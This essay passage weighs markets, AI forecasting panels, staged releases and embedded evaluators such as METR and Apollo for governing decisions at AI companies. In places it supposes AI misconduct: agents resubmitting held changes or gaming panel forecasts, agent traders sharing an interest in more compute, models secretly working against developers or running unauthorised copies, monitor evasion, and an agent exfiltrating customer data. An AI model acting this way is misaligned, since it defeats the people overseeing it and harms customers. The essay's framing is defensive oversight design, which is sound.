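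Late test results also do more damage under a veto than under an approval rule. Suppose a change is equally likely to give a 97% or an 83% chance of a good week. The average is 90%, four points worse than holding the change. Buyers overpay because they expect a refund if a bad result arrives in time to stop the change. Once a timely result is more than about 44% likely, the approve price is above 92 cents and the change is not vetoed. For the price to reach the 96 cents needed for approval, a timely result would have to be about 92% likely.

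A veto doesn't stop the supplier from gaming the market, either. If the supplier's product would lower the chance of a good week to 90%, the supplier only has to raise the approve price from 90 cents to just over 92 to escape the veto. With the market maker's *b* at $100, that costs about $22, compared with $92 to reach the 96 cents needed for approval.

A rival supplier can now pay to block a change. Suppose the supplier will earn $10,000 if the company keeps its present software, and the proposed change would not affect reliability. The supplier can push the approve price from 94 cents to 92 for about $2. The company then puts the change on hold and refunds the $2.

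Another trader can stop this by spending $29 to restore the price. If the correction succeeds, the release goes ahead and the contracts settle, so this trader gets paid, unlike one who blocks a bad change. But the expected gain is only 30 cents. The competitor loses the same amount on average when the push fails, and can easily afford to try again.

The company could limit what the competitor gains by making the veto temporary. A change with a low price would go to an engineer for review instead of being rejected, so the competitor would be paying to delay the change and take up an engineer's time. In the example with 196 good changes, the market would stop about 29 changes a day, including the four harmful ones. At fifteen minutes each, one engineer could review them in a little over seven hours, compared with 50 hours for all 200.

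Agents can weaken a veto by resubmitting changes that were held. Suppose a change lowers the chance of a good week by ten points, spread evenly over the seven days, and traders expect the agent to get it released tomorrow if the company holds it today. Holding it then avoids only one day of risk, so the approve price is just 1.4 cents below the hold price and the veto fails. Overcoming Bias describes the same problem with useful proposals, whose two prices barely differ if traders expect approval soon anyway. Hanson would first use the market to judge whether to commit to leaving the proposal alone for a long time if it loses. A software company could instead refuse unchanged resubmissions for a week.

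Hanson has also suggested a second veto, based on national welfare as the legislature will define it a year later, to protect against a badly defined outcome. Traders who notice that today's definition leaves something out could bet that the legislature will add it. In the earlier example of the change that removes logging, a trader could bet that the company would later count incidents it had failed to log. But the trader would wait a year to be paid, so the company could use this veto only for a few important decisions.

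### When a person makes the final decision

If the market only advises, the engineer can disregard a price that looks wrong. This helps against crude manipulation, but it again lets the engineer decide using information that traders lack, such as the load figures that caused an 11-point gap between the prices conditional on approving and rejecting a change with no effect. Partly for this reason, Hanson prefers that markets make decisions rather than advise on them.

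Deciding some cases at random could give an advisory market prices that reflect what traders believe, but if officials follow those prices, people who want a particular decision have a reason to pay to move them. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes two contractors, Pork, Inc. and Honest Little Guy. The government settles bets only in the 1% of cases where it picks a contractor by coin toss. In the other cases it refunds everyone, and officials choose the contractor with the higher price about 80% of the time.

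Suppose the contract is worth $100,000 to Pork. If Pork keeps its price higher, officials choose it for the contract 79.2% of the time, but its bets settle only 0.5% of the time. Under the essay's formula, Pork could stake almost $16 million before its expected losses exceeded the expected prize. That figure is somewhat too high, because Pork would sometimes win with the lower price too. If officials picked the contractor with the lower price the other 20% of the time, the limit would be about $12 million. Multiplying the settled payouts would remove this advantage, but it has the same drawbacks as Chen and colleagues' lottery.

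Advisory markets have forecast well at some companies. Hanson points out that betting markets consistently beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales. Yet most internal markets have disappeared. According to Asterisk, their champions moved on, managers preferred control to accuracy, and some divisions wanted to keep their information to themselves. Advisory markets are also easy to close because nobody has to follow them.

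An engineer who faces 200 decisions a day might follow almost every price without checking. The market would then in effect be approving the decisions, and the engineer's occasional overrides would make its prices less accurate. Advice makes more sense when the person who receives it has time to ask what explains the price.

### Trusted reviewers

A company may instead let people decide what reaches the market. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* (2026) argues that decision markets based on a token's price need this protection against the tricks with optional promises, vague terms and threats. Reviewers would require enforceable promises, reject proposals with missing details, and refuse or penalise anyone who deliberately makes rejection worse. The post also recommends randomly chosen decisions to deal with selection bias, which reviewers can't remove by reading proposals.

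The reviewers then become worth capturing, because they can let their own bad proposals through and block proposals that would undo them. A reader made much the same point years earlier in a comment on *Futarchy vs. Predictocracy*, a post on Hanson's blog, arguing that whoever polices proposals has a complete veto and so becomes the real decision-maker. The gatekeeper post's author accepts that the remedy prevents some market attacks but requires trust in a central body. The author knows of no other defence against all of the attacks, but doesn't rule one out.

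The holder of Kleros's token described a discount for giving in to extraction. That discount may protect a token whose price reflects the organisation's whole future, but it protects a seven-day contract on reliability much less, because an overpriced supplier may not affect whether the system stays up.

Reviewers of software changes also have to be quick. Reviewing 200 changes a day takes ten hours even at three minutes each, and three minutes is hardly enough to recognise a disguised threat. But reviewers need not read every change if they approve types of change in advance. For example, they might allow any adjustment to retry timing within stated limits, as long as it doesn't alter logging or give any agent new permissions. Software can check those conditions in seconds, and any change that doesn't meet them would wait for a person to review it.

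Hanson's idea of two levels of rules could provide a check on the reviewers. On Overcoming Bias, he suggests using a deeper level, where approval is slower and harder, to restrict what proposals at the faster level can do. He had in mind proposals that merely move wealth from some owners of an organisation to others, a problem he still isn't sure how to solve. The company could use the deeper level to set the list of permitted types, bar reviewers from submitting their own proposals, and require two reviewers to agree on any exception. The reviewers would still be slow, but only a small share of decisions would have to wait for them.

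### Asking the models directly

If most of the traders are AI models, the company could skip the trading. For each change, it could ask ten models to estimate the chance of a good week if the change is approved and if it is held, put each question to each model twice, and take the median answer for each option. That makes 8,000 answers a day for 200 changes. At ten cents an answer, the panel would cost $800 a day, while the sponsor's average risk in the markets is $4,500 with *b* at $100.

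A panel of AI models avoids several of a market's problems. There are no refunds to make anyone overpay, no supplier can buy a forecast by outspending the others, and nobody's money is tied up for seven days. The models can also explain their answers, which an engineer may find more useful than a price. If AI forecasts are as good as the best human ones, there seems to be little reason to pay programs to trade with each other.

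A panel still has the problem of shared mistakes, since ten similar models will miss the same bug whether they trade or answer a question. It also needs good weights, because many weak forecasters can outweigh a few good ones, as they did on Metaculus. By testing models on old changes with known faults, the company can identify the weak ones sooner than a market would.

Polling doesn't automatically produce causal forecasts either. In a private tournament on Covid, where forecasters had almost no money at stake, many concluded that severe lockdowns would be followed by more deaths, because they expected governments to impose lockdowns only when the outlook was already bad. A company that trained its panel on what followed past approvals would teach it to forecast in the same way. The company should instead ask the panel what would happen if the software made the choice regardless of circumstances,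 and score the answers against randomised tests where it can.

An agent could also game a panel by learning which descriptions of a change raise the forecast, and anyone with influence over a model's training could bias it towards a product. In a market, somebody who notices either problem can bet against the models, whereas a critic excluded from a panel has to persuade whoever runs it.

The strongest argument for a market is that it pays people to reveal knowledge that isn't in any document the models can read. The engineer who learned of an unrecorded fault in the payment system could expect to make $415 by trading on it. This incentive works even if the company doesn't know who the engineer is or that the fault exists. A panel can't use the information until somebody volunteers it.

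The company could pay for useful evidence and give it to the panel. This probably works well for a flaw that somebody can demonstrate. It works less well for a hunch, such as an engineer's impression that a team has rushed its tests, because the company can't judge the hunch until later. In a market, traders profit from hunches that turn out right, and nobody has to judge them first. On routine changes, no engineer would trade on a hunch for $2, so a panel is likely to be cheaper and at least as accurate. A market is easier to justify for the payment system, if its closing prices beat the panel's forecasts often enough to repay the subsidy.

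### Releasing in stages

Both a market and a panel forecast the effect of a change before it is made. With a staged release, the company measures the effect while any damage is still small. It installs the change on a random 1% of servers and compares them with the rest. If the changed servers perform as well as the others, the software extends the change to 10%, then half, then all of them. If errors rise past a set limit, the software restores the old version.

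A staged release can test a change quickly. Suppose the company applies the change to 1% of its servers, which handle 10,000 requests a minute, and one request in 1,000 normally fails. If the change doubles the failure rate, those servers will see about 100 failures in five minutes instead of 50. Chance would very rarely produce a difference that large. Because the company picks the servers at random, it can attribute the difference to the change without having to correct a conditional price. Staged releases also supply the randomised results needed to train a panel.

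A staged release misses harms that are slow or don't show up on a few servers. A memory leak may take nine days to bring a system down, and a security hole causes no errors until somebody exploits it. Restoring the old version doesn't recover stolen data. A change that removes logging can even look like an improvement, because the system records fewer failures. Forecasts are most useful for these cases, so a panel or a market would do better to predict what the staged release will miss than error rates that the company can measure in five minutes.

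### Assessors inside the laboratories

For larger decisions, AI companies have recently turned to human evaluators. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced employee-like access for six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators place in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto the METR staff's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

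Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms of OpenAI's arrangement with its assessors. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own monitors missed. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

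These assessors can find things that no public trader could know, but they need time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took eleven weeks at the company, about fifteen interviews and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). An AI company that decides on 200 changes a day would decide on more than 15,000 in that time.

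METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows the same delay. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. It published these findings on 5 November, almost four months later. Some assessments don't aim to keep up with releases. METR designed the exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* to assess companies periodically instead of model by model.

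Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is socially too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges wrote in September, before the six began work under the new terms. METR has since publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the July models and disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about the pace of research. For that assessment, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, a broader right than the narrow categories it announced in October. Access and a right to publish give METR an advisory power. METR seems willing to use it to criticise its host, but this doesn't answer the objections about staffing and authority.

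A market could forecast the assessors' advice before they give it. In July, employees could have bet on whether METR would later find that the new models had crossed the threshold. The company would have had a forecast within days and settled the bets when METR reported. METR would have had to keep its own staff out of the market, and Anthropic would have had to leave the finding unredacted. But traders would have been forecasting METR's judgement, so they would have earned nothing for foreseeing a danger that METR missed.

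### Five decisions

Whether a market should approve, veto or only advise on a decision depends on whether the company can undo it, how often the company makes similar ones, and how soon it learns the result. The frequencies below are assumptions for a large AI company.

| Decision | Can the company undo it? | How often? | How soon do results appear? | Power for a market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine code change | Usually | 200 a day | Minutes to a week | None, or a temporary veto where stakes are high |
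| More computing power for an agent | Yes, but not what the agent did with it | 20 a day | Hours | Approval, under a cap |
| Wider release of a model | Partly | A few times a year | Weeks to years | Advice |
| New training run | It can stop the run, but not recover the cost | A few times a year | Months | Advice on narrow questions |
| Emergency shutdown | Usually | Rarely | Minutes | None |

For most code changes, a staged release with a panel of models is faster than a market and harder to manipulate with money. For the payment system, the company could put enough money into a market to interest its engineers in trading, send the change to one of them for review if the price is low, and pay a bounty for finding flaws.

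An agent's requests for more computing power are the best candidates for approval by price. Suppose an agent asks for twice as many processors for a day, and traders bet on the share of its tasks that will pass their checks with and without the extra processors. Results arrive by the next day, and the company makes the same kind of decision many times. It can also reverse 5% of the market's choices at random, or one request a day, because a wrong choice mostly wastes processors or time. These random reversals let the company pay traders for honest forecasts in both markets. But traders running on the agent's own model may share its interest in growing, and a price based on completed tasks won't reflect what else the agent might do with the processors. People should therefore set a cap on processors that the market can't raise. The company should also check that the market works better than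 lending the agent the processors for an hour and looking at the results.

Outsiders have much more at stake in a wider release of a model. A competitor might earn millions from a delay, so a veto would be worth buying, and the developer's own investors would have as much reason to buy an approval. If the model runs only on the company's own servers, the company can release it to a few customers first and withdraw it later, but it can't take back a model that people have downloaded. Assessors and managers have weeks to consider a wider release, which is enough time to question a market price, so the market's advice is useful.

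Waiting until a training run has finished may be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a misaligned model could start running unauthorised copies inside the company, or corrupt its successor, long before release. The company never sees the same run both started and not started, so it can't check most conditional forecasts. The worst outcomes might also leave nobody able to collect on a bet. A market could still advise on narrow questions that settle during the run, such as whether assessors will find a way past the monitors by the end of the month. People who can see the evidence should decide whether to stop the run, using limits they agreed before it started.

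An emergency shutdown leaves no time for trading. If an agent is copying customer data to an unknown server, a fixed signal should trigger software to cut the agent's access immediately, and an engineer on duty should also be able to cut it. If a market price triggered the shutdown, anyone with a few dollars could switch the system off by moving the price. After the shutdown, the company has hours to decide when to restart, so it could consult a market on whether the fault would return.
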